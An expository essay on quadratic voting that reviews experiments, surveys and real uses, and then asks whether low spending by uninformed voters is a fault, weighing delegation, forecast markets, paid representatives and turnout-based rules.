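Liang ran an experiment in which some voters did not know their stakes. It was a small version of the village that votes on whether to audit its officials. Each group had one official and two taxpayers, recruited online, and voted on an audit that would cost each member 2 points. The official had an opportunity to steal in half of the rounds, on average. If he did and the group did not approve the audit, he gained 6 points and each taxpayer lost 8. Only the official knew whether the opportunity existed.

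A taxpayer would therefore gain 6 points from an audit if the official could steal and lose 2 points if he could not. If her vote were equally likely to decide the result in both cases, her perceived stake would be 2 points in favor of an audit.

As in the village example, the theory predicted that quadratic voting would do badly. Ten groups completed the 20 rounds in which they used both rules.

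| | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Official's average vote when he can steal | 1.68 against | 1.00 against |
| Official's average vote when he cannot steal | None | 0.10 for |
| Each taxpayer's average vote | 0.58 for | 0.87 for |
| Audits when the official can steal | 25% | 54% |
| Audits when the official cannot steal | 91% | 77% |
| Group's average result under quadratic voting | −7.26 points | −6.21 points |

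As predicted, groups audited officials more often when there was nothing to steal, but the difference was much smaller than expected. The average result under one person, one vote was −6.28 points, so the two rules performed about equally. Both did worse than a coin toss, which would have lost the groups an average of 5.5 points.

Some officials acted against their own interests, which explains part of the gap between the predicted and actual results. Officials voted for an audit in 10 of the 101 rounds in which they could steal, although the audit would stop them, and in 35 of the 99 rounds in which they could not, although it would only cost them money. The same three people played together throughout and saw the vote totals after each round, so some officials may have been cooperating in the hope of favors later.

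Mistakes are another possible explanation. Participants could have earned only about 2 cents more per round by playing the predicted strategy, and Liang found no sign that they came closer to it with practice. Liang's estimate of how much participants cared about each other's earnings is too imprecise to decide between the two explanations.

The taxpayers bought about 50% more votes than the theory predicts for people in their position, though the difference could be due to chance. They never played a round in which they knew whether the official could steal, so the experiment cannot show how many more votes they would have bought if they had known.

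The sample is also very small. Nine groups, with 27 people in total, finished all 40 rounds. Six of the nine groups chose one person, one vote for the later rounds.

### Four proposals in California

In studies of real political questions, respondents' knowledge and ignorance are real, but the researcher no longer knows their true stakes. In May 2016, Casella and Sanchez recruited 647 Californians through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and asked them about four proposals that campaigners were preparing for the November ballot: bilingual classes in public schools, immigration checks by the police, the time teachers must wait for tenure, and public votes on infrastructure projects costing more than $2 billion.

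Respondents said how they would vote on each of four proposals, or abstained, and then divided 100 points among the proposals by importance. About half of them then used a simplified form of quadratic voting. Earlier surveys, such as the one in *Quadratic voting in the wild* (Quarfoot, von Kohorn and Slavin, 2017), had used special software and a training video. Casella and Sanchez instead offered a choice of four ballots. The last column of the table gives the weights that a budget of four credits would produce if each vote's weight were exactly the square root of the credits spent on it.

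| Ballot | Weight of each vote | Weight under an exactly squared price |
|---|---|---|
| One vote on each of four proposals | 1 | 1 |
| Votes on three proposals | 1.2 | 1.15 |
| Votes on two proposals | 1.5 | 1.41 |
| A vote on one proposal | 2 | 2 |

To give the choices some consequence, Casella and Sanchez promised $250 to an organization that supported any proposal that passed.

Of the 313 usable respondents in this half, 40% chose the single heavy vote, leaving the other three proposals without a vote. Only 24% should have done so, judging by the importance points they had assigned. The ballots with two or three votes carried slightly more weight than an exact quadratic rule would give them, so the weights do not explain why so many respondents chose the single vote.

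Casella and Sanchez describe this pattern as a bias toward fewer, heavier votes. Doubt about a proposal's effects could also have contributed. Casella and Sanchez told respondents that an issue's importance does not depend on being for or against the proposal. A respondent might therefore give teachers' tenure many points because she considers it very important, but be unsure whether a longer wait for tenure would improve schools. In that case she should give it few votes. Her ballot would then look too concentrated compared with her points, although it would be sensible given her doubt. Without a question about what respondents knew, this explanation cannot be separated from a simple liking for the heaviest vote.

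The remaining respondents tried storable votes, which gave them one ordinary vote on each proposal and one bonus vote to add wherever they liked. Among them, 74% put the bonus vote on the proposal to which they had given the most points. Casella and Sanchez allowed for the possibility that some people favor whatever issue is most familiar, but they assumed that the two education proposals were the familiar ones rather than asking respondents. They found that people mostly followed their priorities, with a fairly large random element.

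#### Whether the results improved

Quadratic voting produced the same result as majority voting on all four proposals, but it came close to changing the result on immigration. That proposal lost by 136 people to 130, and by 124.6 to 124.4 once the votes were weighted.

One set of four results is little evidence of how the rules usually perform, so Casella and Sanchez simulated 10,000 elections by drawing respondents at random from their sample. They tried several assumptions about how people vote, including the respondents' actual choices. On average, at least one minority won in 30% of the quadratic voting simulations. Measured in importance points, quadratic voting achieved 98% of the possible gain over random decisions, compared with 94% for majority voting, a difference that could be due to chance.

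Respondents were worse off overall in 31% of the simulations in which at least one minority won. The figure fell to 13% when Casella and Sanchez combined the two halves of their sample and replaced actual choices with modeled behavior. In the combined sample, quadratic voting achieved 97% of the possible gain, storable votes 94% and majority voting 89%.

Quadratic voting did even better when everyone also had to cast an ordinary vote on each proposal. The ordinary votes partly offset the tendency to concentrate on one issue. They would also give some weight to the opinions of people who spend nothing on a proposal, whether because they care less about it or are unsure.

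These gains are measured by the respondents' own estimates of what matters to them. If a person underrates an issue because she does not know how it affects her, she gives it too few points and too few votes, and the outcome still counts as a success in the simulations. Drawing new samples from the same respondents does not correct this, because it reproduces any mistake they share.

### Whether votes predict what people do

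Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024), in *Who cares?*, checked survey answers against behavior. They asked a representative sample of US citizens about ten policy issues and randomly assigned each person to one of three methods. The first was a standard scale for favoring or opposing a policy a little, moderately or a great deal. The second added a question about how important the issue was to the respondent personally. The third gave each respondent 100 voice credits to spend across all ten issues, and the credits used on an issue equaled the square of the votes cast on it.

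Respondents could then act on their opinions, for example by donating to a group that campaigns for gun control or writing to a senator about the minimum wage. A good measure of intensity should separate people who act from those who do not.

The standard scale did reasonably well, and the question about importance improved it somewhat. Quadratic voting gave the most consistent improvement. It was especially useful for distinguishing people who would all have chosen the same answer on the standard scale, because someone who says she strongly favors every policy her party supports cannot buy many votes on all of them.

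If votes predict behavior, such as writing to a senator, that is evidence that they reflect perceived stakes, because people act on what they believe. It does not by itself show that they reflect true stakes. A worker who does not realize that a higher minimum wage would raise her pay may neither buy votes for it nor write to her senator. Her votes would then match her behavior but understate what she has to gain.

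Public opinion researchers often report that people's views on policy have little to do with their material interests. Cavaillé and colleagues also found only a weak connection when they used the standard scale, but votes bought with credits helped distinguish people who would benefit directly from a policy from those it would not affect. At least some beneficiaries must therefore have known enough to spend more on the policies that would help them. The comparison does not show whether beneficiaries who knew less about a policy also spent less on it.

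Cavaillé and colleagues suggest that quadratic voting may even help people who start without a settled opinion, because comparing issues makes them realize which ones they care about. They also caution that some people may find the task too demanding and fall back on a rule of thumb, while others may run short of credits and choose more or less at random which issues to cut. In either case, a small number of votes would not mean that the voter cared little or knew little.

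### Unspent credits and issues left at zero

Respondents in that survey did not have to use all their credits, although they had no reason to save any. According to RadicalxChange's *Quadratic Voting in New York City*, about 18% of participants in a real vote there left some of their credits unspent.

The organizers took this as a sign that some people had not fully understood the interface, even though 80% said they were satisfied with the voting process. They had provided written instructions, a video and a display showing credits as blocks. A message also reminded people of unspent credits before they submitted their ballots. People who ignored that reminder may have been confused, been in a hurry or had no opinion on the remaining choices.

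The number of unused credits would help to tell these cases apart. A voter with 100 credits who casts seven votes on each of two issues has used 98. She can use the other two only by casting single votes on two other issues, and she may not think it worth the trouble. A voter who leaves 60 credits unused has given up much more influence. If she had a clear opinion on another issue, she could have cast seven votes on it.

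Zeros are also hard to interpret when the ballot is long. In 2019, 41 Democrats in the Colorado House ranked 107 spending bills with 100 credits each, according to BloombergQuint's *A New Way of Voting That Makes Zealotry Expensive*. A legislator who cast whole votes had to leave at least seven bills at zero, even if she had studied and supported all of them. If she cast two votes on each of 25 bills, she had no credits left for the other 82.

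None of the legislators put everything on one bill, and many put a few votes on each of many bills. Under the previous method, each had picked 10 or 15 bills without indicating which mattered most. Posner and Weyl note that when people divide a budget of ordinary points instead, they often put points only on the few issues that interest them most. In Colorado, the small number of credits needed for a first vote seems to have encouraged legislators to spread their votes, as intended.

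Legislators may not have understood the bills on which they cast a single vote. A first vote uses one credit out of 100, so a legislator could cast it to support a colleague or a bill whose title she liked. House members mostly favored bills from their own chamber, perhaps because they put too few credits on unfamiliar Senate bills, or perhaps out of loyalty to colleagues.

### Leaving a free vote unused

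Ordinary elections provide more evidence about uninformed voters, because people can abstain or leave part of a ballot blank. Gualdani and Sinha found that fewer people would have abstained from the 2017 British general election if they had been fully informed.

They used a post-election survey to look for all the combinations of preferences and beliefs that could explain how people voted, however much each voter had learned. They did not measure what anyone knew or observe anyone becoming better informed, so their conclusion depends on their model of how voters compare parties.

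The California survey gives a simpler example of people leaving a free vote unused. Respondents assigned the most points overall to immigration. Yet in the half of the sample that used quadratic voting, 47 of 313 people (15%) did not take a side on it when Casella and Sanchez first asked how they would vote.

Leaving races blank on an ordinary ballot is weak evidence about underspending in quadratic voting. A voter who skips a race saves nothing she could use elsewhere, but under quadratic voting she can spend the saved credits on another issue, so she has a reason to hold back even if she has an opinion. Someone who fills in only the top of a long ballot might therefore behave quite differently if the unused votes could strengthen her choice for president.

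An ordinary ballot also doesn't record most degrees of doubt. If a voter cares only about her own average gain and is only 60% sure that a proposal would help her, she should still cast a free vote for it, but her doubt would sharply reduce the number of votes she bought with money. Turnout figures would not show this effect because they would count her as a full participant.

People may also abstain for reasons that would not lead them to underspend credits, such as fatigue at the end of a long ballot. And when voters share a goal, a poorly informed person may abstain to avoid overruling people who know more. Her abstention is then weak evidence of how she would spend credits on an issue where her interests conflict with other people's.

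### What blockchain voters pay for votes

Some online financial platforms let people buy votes with money, which few elections allow. Their users hold tokens that give them a share of the platform's earnings and a right to vote on its decisions. Rossello, Balietti and colleagues (2026), in *Voters' Preferences and the Willingness to Pay for Voting Rights*, analyzed 230,000 votes on such platforms.

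They separated the value of a vote from the value of the token by using the record date, which determines which tokens count in a particular decision. A token bought just before this date includes a vote on the proposal, while one bought just after does not. Both carry the same claim on earnings, so the difference between their prices is the price of the vote.

The price comes from a trading pool, which holds a stock of the platform's tokens and a stock of ether, a widely used cryptocurrency. A fixed formula keeps the product of the two stocks constant, apart from fees. If the pool holds x tokens and y ether, someone who buys q tokens must pay

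yq/(x − q).

With 1,000 tokens and 100 ether in the pool, 10 tokens cost 1.01 ether and 20 tokens cost 2.04. Doubling the purchase roughly doubles the cost, whereas quadratic voting would quadruple it. The price climbs steeply only when someone buys a large part of the pool. Each token carries one vote, so for most buyers the system is close to linear voting.

Rossello and colleagues find that people who voted against the status quo were willing to pay 14% more for their voting rights than people who voted to keep it. The difference was 8.3% for proposals about new features and 32% for proposals about partnerships.

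These percentages rest on a less direct measure of intensity than a purchase of votes on a single issue. For each voter, Rossello and colleagues calculated what the tokens she held would have cost just before and just after the record date, whether or not she bought them then. Someone who bought her tokens years earlier as an investment gets the same figure as someone who bought the same number the day before the record date in order to vote. On any one proposal, the measure can differ between voters only if they hold different numbers of tokens.

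The findings about closeness matter more for quadratic voting. When expected turnout was 10% higher, the average price of a vote was 16% lower. Votes were also cheaper on platforms where past decisions had been less divided. Both results make sense if people pay less for a vote that is less likely to decide the outcome.

The effect of p varied among voters. On cybersecurity proposals, people who regularly dissented were willing to pay more than others, and the difference grew as their chance of deciding the result rose. This is roughly what one would expect if a voter multiplies her stake by p. On business strategy, regular dissenters were willing to pay less on average, but the difference shrank and then reversed as their chance of deciding the result rose. Rossello and colleagues explain this by common values, arguing that a voter who may well decide the outcome has more reason to consider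 what would be good for the whole platform.

The simple formula for quadratic voting cannot produce such a reversal, because a higher p increases everyone's votes by the same proportion. If voters on other issues behave like those in the business strategy decisions, their votes would depend partly on how close they expected the result to be, even when their private stakes stayed the same.

The study also finds that how often people have voted before can raise or lower what they are willing to pay. But voting experience is a poor substitute for knowledge of a particular proposal, because a frequent voter may never have read its technical details.

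### How to test underspending directly

To test whether ignorance causes underspending, a researcher would need to observe each voter's knowledge of an issue, her stake in it and the votes she buys. A small change to Goeree and Zhang's experiment would provide all three. The experimenter could tell each person how much she would gain or lose, but give her only a signal of known accuracy about which option would bring the gain.

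At the lower price in their experiment, someone with a value of 70 points should buy 7 votes if the signal is always right, 4.2 if it is right 80% of the time, and 1.4 if it is right 60% of the time. The experimenter would have to allow fractional votes, since rounding could hide these differences. A computer could cast the other votes at random to keep p the same whatever the accuracy of the signal.

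If people with weak signals bought 3 or 4 votes instead of 1.4, doubt would matter less in practice than the theory suggests. People with small stakes bought many extra votes in Zürich, so this is a real possibility. If people with weak signals bought no votes, dislike of unknown odds would not explain it, because they would know how accurate their signal was. They might instead be treating a weak opinion as no opinion.

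A survey could extend the test to real issues by asking respondents factual questions about each issue, and how sure they are that a policy would help them, before giving them credits to spend. Political scientists have long measured voters' knowledge with such questions or with interviewers' ratings, as Gualdani and Sinha note. People who know more about an issue often care more about it, so a correlation between knowledge and credits spent would be weak evidence that knowledge itself affects spending.

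Random assignment would deal with this problem. The researcher could give a randomly chosen half of the respondents a short, neutral briefing on one issue, such as how a zoning rule would affect tenants and homeowners. If doubt had led people to put fewer credits on that issue, those who were unsure before the briefing should now put more on it and fewer on the others. People who had been confident might do the opposite if they learned that the effects were less certain than they thought. These changes could cancel out on average, so the researcher would have to compare briefed and unbriefed respondents who started with the same level of confidence.

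## Is low spending by uninformed voters a fault?

A voter who spends little on an issue she does not understand may be using her votes sensibly and still end up with a result that harms her. The argument that this is a fault of quadratic voting depends on four claims:

1. People often have large stakes in issues they do not understand.
2. They buy votes according to their perceived stakes, so they underspend on those issues.
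3. One side of an issue underspends more than the other.
4. Another voting rule would do better.

The conclusion depends on all of them. If both sides underspend equally, for example, the side with more at stake still wins. If every other voting rule does worse, the harm comes from voters' ignorance, and changing the rule would not remove it.

### Stakes that voters overlook

Ford gives the example of insurance rules for cancer patients with pre-existing conditions. Few people have time to follow such a narrow subject, but the rules affect everyone, because anyone might get cancer and need coverage. Suppose a healthy resident has a 1% chance of needing coverage that would be worth $100,000 to her. Her stake is about $1,000, though she may never have heard of the rules.

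However, it is often unclear who can say what a voter's true stake is. An economist who tells tenants that a zoning rule would save them $1,000 is making a forecast, and other economists may disagree. Most questions on a long ballot also matter little to most people, so voters are usually right to ignore them.

This objection is weaker when somebody can calculate the stake. If a bank knows that a new fee will bring in $50 million from a million customers, the average customer will pay $50 whether or not she notices. Such cases exist, but nobody knows how common they are among the issues that voters neglect.

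### Whether votes follow perceived stakes

Kaplow and Kominers (2017) expect social and psychological forces to determine most of what voters do. A voter who casts one vote on every question out of habit or duty does not underspend when she is uninformed, because her votes do not depend on what she thinks is at stake.

If voters ignore their perceived stakes, the usual defense of quadratic voting fails too, because they do not buy fewer votes when they are unsure and so do not leave decisions to people who know more. In Goeree and Zhang's experiment, people with more at stake bought more votes, though not in proportion to their stakes. We can therefore reasonably expect some underspending, but probably less than the formula predicts.

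### Silence and distraction

Ford makes the stronger charge that quadratic voting risks "incentivizing and even rewarding voters to be apathetic". A voter who spreads 100 credits evenly over ten equally important issues casts 3.2 votes on each. If she ignores five of them, she can cast 4.5 votes on each of the others, or 41% more. Under one person, one vote, leaving some questions blank gives her no extra influence on the rest. Ford adds that getting people to vote at all is hard enough without asking them to pay for votes on matters whose importance to them is unclear.

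Ford's other concern, distraction politics, can reverse a result under a fixed budget even if voters notice what else is being decided.

Suppose 1,000 people connected with banks want higher overdraft fees and care about nothing else on the ballot. They cast 10 votes each, for a total of 10,000. Two thousand customers oppose the fees but care just as much about a controversial monument, so they cast 7.1 votes each against the fees, for a total of about 14,100, and the fees fail. The banks then persuade the customers that the monument matters three times as much as it does. Each customer now casts only 3.2 votes against the fees, and the fees pass by 10,000 votes to about 6,300. Under one person, one vote, the customers would win by two to one with or without the campaign, as long as they still voted on the fees.

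It is hard to decide what counts as a distraction. If the customers really care three times as much about the monument, they are using their credits exactly as they are meant to under quadratic voting. Ford assumes that what voters care about is sometimes a poor guide to what affects them.

### Uneven underspending

Uneven underspending reverses the result only if it outweighs the difference in stakes. If customers have five times as much at stake as the banks but act on only a quarter of it, they still win.

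This reply does not cover every case, because the conditions that give someone a large stake often also make them well informed. A firm that would gain $1 million from a rule can afford to study it, while each of a million customers who would lose $5 has little reason to. Together the customers have $5 million at stake, but they lose the vote if they notice less than a fifth of it. Trade associations widen this gap in information. Distraction campaigns widen it deliberately, since the people who run them know which issue to save their own credits for.

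### Whether equal votes would do better

A voter who underspends would not necessarily benefit from spending more. Suppose she has 100 credits, with $1,000 at stake in a familiar issue and $3,000 in an unfamiliar one, and each vote she casts on an issue has a 0.1% chance of deciding it. The table compares the split of credits she would choose with an even split, which gives her 7.1 votes on each issue and, like one person, one vote, weights the issues equally.

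| What she knows about the unfamiliar issue | Votes she chooses, familiar and unfamiliar | Expected benefit from her choice | Expected benefit from an even division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 3.2 and 9.5 | $31.62 | $28.28 |
| Which side she is on, but she thinks her stake is only $100 | 10.0 and 1.0 | $12.94 | $28.28 |
| The size of her stake, but she is only 60% sure which side she is on | 8.6 and 5.1 | $11.66 | $11.31 |
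| The size of her stake, but not which side she is on | 10.0 and 0 | $10.00 | $7.07 |

Splitting credits evenly more than doubles the benefit for a voter who knows which side she is on but badly underestimates her stake. It harms a voter who has no idea which side she is on, because it makes her spend half her credits on a guess, and more votes would not give her the knowledge she lacks.

The case against quadratic voting is therefore strongest for voters like a bank customer who knows that a fee would cost her something but not how much. One person, one vote counts her opposition in full if she votes. It also does better than quadratic voting when many people lean weakly but mostly correctly toward the side that would benefit them, as in the harbor wall vote, but worse when most people lean weakly the wrong way, as in the water treatment plant vote.

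### The case for spending little

One person, one vote has the same weakness when people guess at random. Suppose 100 informed voters favor the better option by 60 to 40, and another 900 people vote by tossing a coin. The guesses cancel out on average, but in a given election one side typically gets about 30 more of them than the other, which is larger than the informed voters' lead of 20. As a result, the guessers defeat the better option about a quarter of the time. Under quadratic voting, people who knew they were guessing would buy no votes.

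Low spending can also improve a decision when people want the same thing. A resident who knows little about water treatment loses nothing by leaving the choice to engineers who drink the same water. Weyl hoped that quadratic voting would combine the knowledge of people with shared goals better than ordinary voting does, because it lets them express how strong their evidence is.

Its defenders add that this is an egalitarian way to recognize expertise. A government that gave experts more votes would have to decide who they were, and would probably rely on degrees and reputations. Under quadratic voting, people decide for themselves when they know enough to spend heavily, so a tenant who has read the zoning code can have as much influence as a professor. But so can someone who wrongly thinks she understands the code, because how much people spend depends on how confident they are, whether or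 not they are right.

Low spending may also be fair if, as one view of democratic legitimacy holds, citizens are entitled to an equal opportunity to influence major decisions but do not have to use it. On that view, someone who saves her credits because an issue matters little to her has no complaint when others decide it. Equal budgets of credits seem to provide this equal opportunity, while money does not, because a poor citizen gives up more than a rich one to buy the same votes.

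We can see the appeal of credits by thinking of public decisions as things citizens own together. If two people jointly own a house and a boat, neither can claim the house just by wanting it more, but they may agree that one takes the house and the other the boat. Voters who spend credits on different issues make a similar trade.

The comparison also shows a problem with the fairness argument. A man who unknowingly sells a valuable painting from his attic has traded voluntarily, but he may still have grounds to complain, especially if the buyer knew its value. Similarly, a voter who does not know that an issue affects her has not meaningfully chosen to leave it to others, whereas one who knows that she does not understand the issue can reasonably make that choice.

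### Wants and interests

Critics and defenders can agree about all of these examples and still disagree about whether low spending is a fault, because they may expect votes to measure different things. If votes should measure what people want, a voter who does not care about overdraft fees is right to cast no votes on them. If votes should measure what is good for people, she makes a mistake by casting none whenever the fees would cost her money.

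Posner and Weyl sometimes say that the purpose of quadratic voting is to give weight to people's interests, and sometimes that it is to give weight to their preferences. Interests and preferences are the same for the fully informed voters in the theory but differ for everyone else, and the voting rule can respond only to preferences.

In *My thoughts on quadratic voting and politics as education* (Marginal Revolution, 2015), the economist Tyler Cowen praises the pricing rule as a new idea but considers efficiency too narrow a test of a political system. He argues that politics should do more than process the preferences people already have. On this view, a system could count current preferences perfectly and still fail if it left people with poorly considered ones.

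But someone has to judge what is good for voters if their own opinions do not settle it. A government that added votes on behalf of people it considered mistaken could use this power to overrule anyone who disagreed with it. This is a good reason to let voters decide how to spend their credits, even if some decide badly, but it does not make the resulting totals an accurate measure of stakes.

Ober (2017), in *Equality, legitimacy, interests, and preferences*, argues that citizens have equal interests in many public matters, such as national defense. He concludes that quadratic voting is unsuitable for these matters because it is designed to measure differences in the intensity of preferences that should not exist. He also objects that unequal votes deny citizens equal respect and could lead to civil strife. Defenders reply that people disagree even about defense, because they have different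 views on violence, intervention abroad and how threatening other countries are.

On Ober's premise that everyone's stake is the same size, differences in spending reflect people's knowledge or mistakes, not their interests. The extra weight of informed voters is then useful if everyone wants the same result, but it only distorts the count if people want different results, because with equal stakes the majority already has more at stake in total.

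#### Wealth as another gap

When people pay for votes with money, differences in wealth can keep votes from reflecting interests, even if everyone is fully informed. Suppose a proposal would harm 30 rich residents by 100 units of well-being each and help 70 poor residents, and an extra dollar matters three times as much to a poor resident as to a rich one. The proposal does more good than harm if each poor resident gains more than about 43 units. But because poor residents are willing to pay only a third as much for each unit, it passes under quadratic voting only if they each gain more than about 129.

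Ignorance multiplies the effect of wealth. If each poor resident is only 60% sure that she would gain rather than lose the same amount, she buys a fifth as many votes as she would if she were certain, and the proposal passes only if the true gain is more than 643 units each. Under one person, one vote, it would pass however small the gain was, which would be a mistake if the gain were below 43 units each but correct if it were above that. Using voice credits instead of money removes the effect of wealth but not that of ignorance.

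#### Whose interests the informed voters share

Among people who think votes should serve voters' interests, the remaining disagreement is partly factual. Low spending is harmless, or even useful, if the people who do spend want what the low spenders would want if they were better informed, as when engineers and their neighbors both want clean water. It is harmful if they want the opposite, as when banks want higher fees than their customers do.

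On many issues, informed voters share some interests with uninformed voters but not others. Doctors know more than patients about which treatments work, and they share the patients' wish for good ones, but they may also want higher fees. A patient who leaves health policy to doctors benefits from their knowledge of treatments but may end up with higher fees. She would do best to spend her credits on the questions where her interests differ from the doctors', but she has to know enough to recognize those questions.

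### Delegating credits

A voter who knows she does not understand an issue could give her credits for it to someone who does. Ford proposes a similar system that uses ordinary votes instead of credits. He sorts public questions into broad topics, such as health, and divides those into narrower ones. Each citizen votes directly on the few topics she follows and names a delegate for each of the others, and the delegate can pass her vote on to a specialist.

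Ford calculates that this would require fairly little work. In a city of 100,000 voters with 1,000 narrow topics, if every voter followed one topic, each topic would have about 100 direct participants. The topics would be arranged in three levels, with ten branches at the top and each branch splitting into ten at the next level, so a voter would need at most nine delegates per level, or 27 in all. She could also name one general delegate to choose the specialists.

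Quadratic voting would have a limited role. If Alice cares more about health than about the environment, she could assign four parts of her voting power to health and one to the environment, making her health vote twice as strong as her environment vote. Ford considers this safe because Alice would be comparing only a few familiar topics. Keeping unrelated topics apart would also limit how many credits a scandal in one could draw away from another.

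If voters could delegate credits directly, the system would have to keep each person's credits in a separate account, because casting n votes takes n² credits. Suppose 100 people each give a delegate 25 credits. If she uses each person's credits separately, she casts 5 votes for each of them, or 500 in total. If the credits go into a single account, the 2,500 credits yield only 50 votes, and the people who delegated lose nine-tenths of their influence.

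Separate accounts make it more attractive to gather other people's credits. Ford describes a voter, Eve, who has four credits and can cast two votes with them. If she can secretly pay four uninterested people one credit each to cast one vote each for her side, she gets four votes for the same four credits. He suggests preventing this with ballots that don't let voters prove how they voted. But people who delegate need to know how their delegate voted, or they cannot replace one who betrays them.

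Delegation makes up for uninformed voters' low spending only if they can recognize someone who knows more than they do and shares their interests. A tenant who cannot tell whether a zoning rule would help her may also be unable to tell whether an adviser is working for her landlord. Somebody also has to define the topics on which voters delegate. Ford points out that classifying the link between air quality and cancer under the environment instead of health would change who votes on it.

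The Hoover Institution's *Liquid Democracy* (2025) reports some signs of promise in systems that let people vote directly or choose a delegate, but also low participation, concentrated votes and weak civic incentives. On 18 blockchain platforms, holders delegated an average of 17% of their voting tokens, and the most popular delegates received much of that. A delegate who votes for thousands of people could reduce the harm from their silence, but her mistakes would affect all of their votes.

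### Collecting forecasts separately

Another approach is to ask people both what they know about a proposal's effects and how much they care about the result. *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* presents a mechanism for this called SQUAP ("Synthetic players QUAdratic transfer mechanism with Predictions").

Suppose a company's shareholders are choosing between two factories. Factory A is worth $10 million to the shareholders and factory B is worth $9 million. Neighbors, who have no vote, would gain $1 million from A and $4 million from B. Factory B is the better choice because its total benefit is $13 million, compared with $11 million for A. Nobody knows the neighbors' benefits for certain, but some shareholders have evidence about them. SQUAP works in four steps.

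1. Shareholders bet on how much each factory would benefit the neighbors. The bets produce a forecast for each factory.
2. Shareholders buy votes on the factories at a squared price. The organizers add simulated voters, who buy votes as people would if they stood to receive the forecast benefits.
3. A formula turns the vote totals into probabilities, and a random draw selects the factory. More votes make a factory more likely to win, but each factory always has some chance.
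4. Once the neighbors' actual benefit from the chosen factory is known, the organizers settle the bets on it. They divide each payment by the probability that this factory had of winning.

The division in the last step keeps people's bets from influencing their votes. Suppose a shareholder's forecasts would earn her $10 for either factory, and A has an 80% chance of winning. She receives $12.50 if A wins and $50 if B wins, so she expects $10 from each forecast, or $20 in total. If her votes changed the odds to 50-50, she would receive $20 whichever factory won, so her expected payment would not change. She therefore cannot profit by voting for the factory she knows more about.

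People might also bet dishonestly to sway the vote. The mechanism limits this by making the bets large enough that a misleading forecast costs more than most people could gain from a different decision. With two options, even the worst equilibrium comes close to the best possible total benefit when that total is large compared with any one person's stake. The guaranteed limit on the loss falls as the ratio of total benefit to individual stake rises. It is inversely proportional to the ratio to the power 2/5, so a ratio 32 times as large cuts the limit to a quarter.

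SQUAP does not directly correct underspending, because it assumes that voters already know what each option is worth to them. Its forecasts cover only people who do not vote. The same procedure could forecast effects on voters, but how people would respond strategically is an open question.

A simpler adaptation would be to publish the forecasts before the vote. If bettors predicted that a zoning rule would raise the average tenant's rent by $500 a year, tenants could revise their estimates of their own stakes and buy votes accordingly. In the vote on the harbor wall, residents would have learned from a reliable forecast which way the floodwater would go. But organizers who published forecasts about voters should not also add simulated voters to represent those people, because that would count the same losses twice.

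This remedy works only if the effects are measurable after the decision, well-informed people are willing to bet on them, and voters believe the resulting forecast. It would work better for effects on rents than for the value of a monument. A forecast of the average effect would also leave some voters unsure whether they would do better or worse than average.

### Paying people to learn

Neither delegates nor bettors help much if nobody studies the proposal. *Rewarding Informed Voting in PoS Governance* (Beccuti and Schneider, 2026) examines how to pay representatives to study proposals, using the example of Cardano, a blockchain whose token holders can delegate their votes to representatives.

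In the model, a proposal is either good or bad. Each representative chooses how much effort to put into studying it and receives a signal whose accuracy rises steadily from 50% with no effort to 100% at maximum effort. Token holders delegate more votes to representatives who make more effort. The representatives do not care about the outcome, so they work only for the payment.

A fixed budget limits how much the representatives can learn. Suppose the budget is enough to perfectly inform two people, good and bad proposals are equally common, and the representatives divide the work evenly. The table shows the highest accuracy they could reach if the entire budget went to studying.

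| Representatives | Accuracy of each | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 83% | 93% |
| 101 | 51% | 58% |
| 10,001 | 50.01% | 51% |

Adding representatives leaves so little money for each that a large group does little better than a coin toss. Beccuti and Schneider prove that this happens under any payment rule if everyone makes the same effort and the cost of effort rises linearly. Their result does not rule out concentrating the money on a few people, who could learn much more.

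Representatives must also have a reason to vote according to what they learn. If their pay depends only on effort, they neither gain nor lose by voting honestly. Beccuti and Schneider's alternative pays only the winning side, and only if that side includes a majority of the representatives. When all representatives have made the same effort and the others vote honestly, each does strictly better by voting honestly too. For some budgets, this rule also leads them to study more.

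The drawback is that representatives may try to vote with the majority. If each expects all the others to approve a proposal, she should approve it too, even if her evidence is against it, because rejecting it would not change the result and she would lose her pay. Beccuti and Schneider acknowledge that such equilibria can exist alongside the honest ones.

No payment rule can make honest voting strictly best in every situation when one answer is more likely from the start. Suppose 70% of proposals are good, and all but one of the representatives have signals that are right 60% of the time. Their signals are too weak to outweigh the initial odds, so they approve every proposal. The remaining representative's signal is right 80% of the time, so she should follow it. But the system cannot observe whether a proposal is good, and the others' votes contain no information about that, so the system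 cannot pay her more for being right.

Paying representatives gives them a reason to learn, but the model assumes that there is a correct answer and that representatives have no interests of their own. Banks and their customers, for example, may disagree about a fee even after both have studied it. The model also uses ordinary weighted votes, so it does not show how paid representatives would spend credits under quadratic voting.

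### Letting turnout decide who decides

Low participation could also be a sign that someone else should decide. In *Cloud Voting*, Gersbach and Kolleck (2026) propose inviting a random panel of citizens to vote on an issue while parliament makes its own recommendation. The constitution would set in advance which recommendation takes effect at each level of turnout among the panel. In the simplest version, parliament decides if turnout is below a threshold, and the citizens decide otherwise.

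In the model, citizens want the same policy but differ in how strongly it affects them. They have more reason to learn about an issue when it is important, and informed citizens are more likely to vote. High turnout is therefore evidence both that the issue matters and that the citizens' recommendation is reliable. Parliament knows how important the issue is and has evidence about the right policy, but it may be biased.

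If parliament's bias is small, a single threshold is best. If the bias is so large that parliament always ignores its evidence, parliament is never better than the panel. A moderately biased parliament follows its bias on minor issues and its evidence on important ones.

Suppose parliament is right 60% of the time when turnout is low or medium and 80% of the time when it is high, while the panel is right 55% of the time at low turnout, 70% at medium and 75% at high. If a mistake does the same harm whichever institution makes it, the panel should decide at medium turnout and parliament at low and high turnout. Choosing the more reliable institution at each level reduces mistakes, but this calculation assumes that the new rule does not change who votes or what voters learn. Gersbach and Kolleck do not prove that the benefit would remain once people responded to the rule.

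An equivalent for quadratic voting might send an issue to parliament when voters spend fewer credits on it than some threshold. This would keep a small group from winning just because nobody else noticed the issue. But the rule would make sense only if low spending were a sign that the issue is unimportant or that parliament would handle it better. Ford's critique concerns important issues that attract little spending because voters do not know they are important. Banks that could distract voters from overdraft fees could also push spending below the threshold, and would have good reason to if they had more influence in parliament than with the public.
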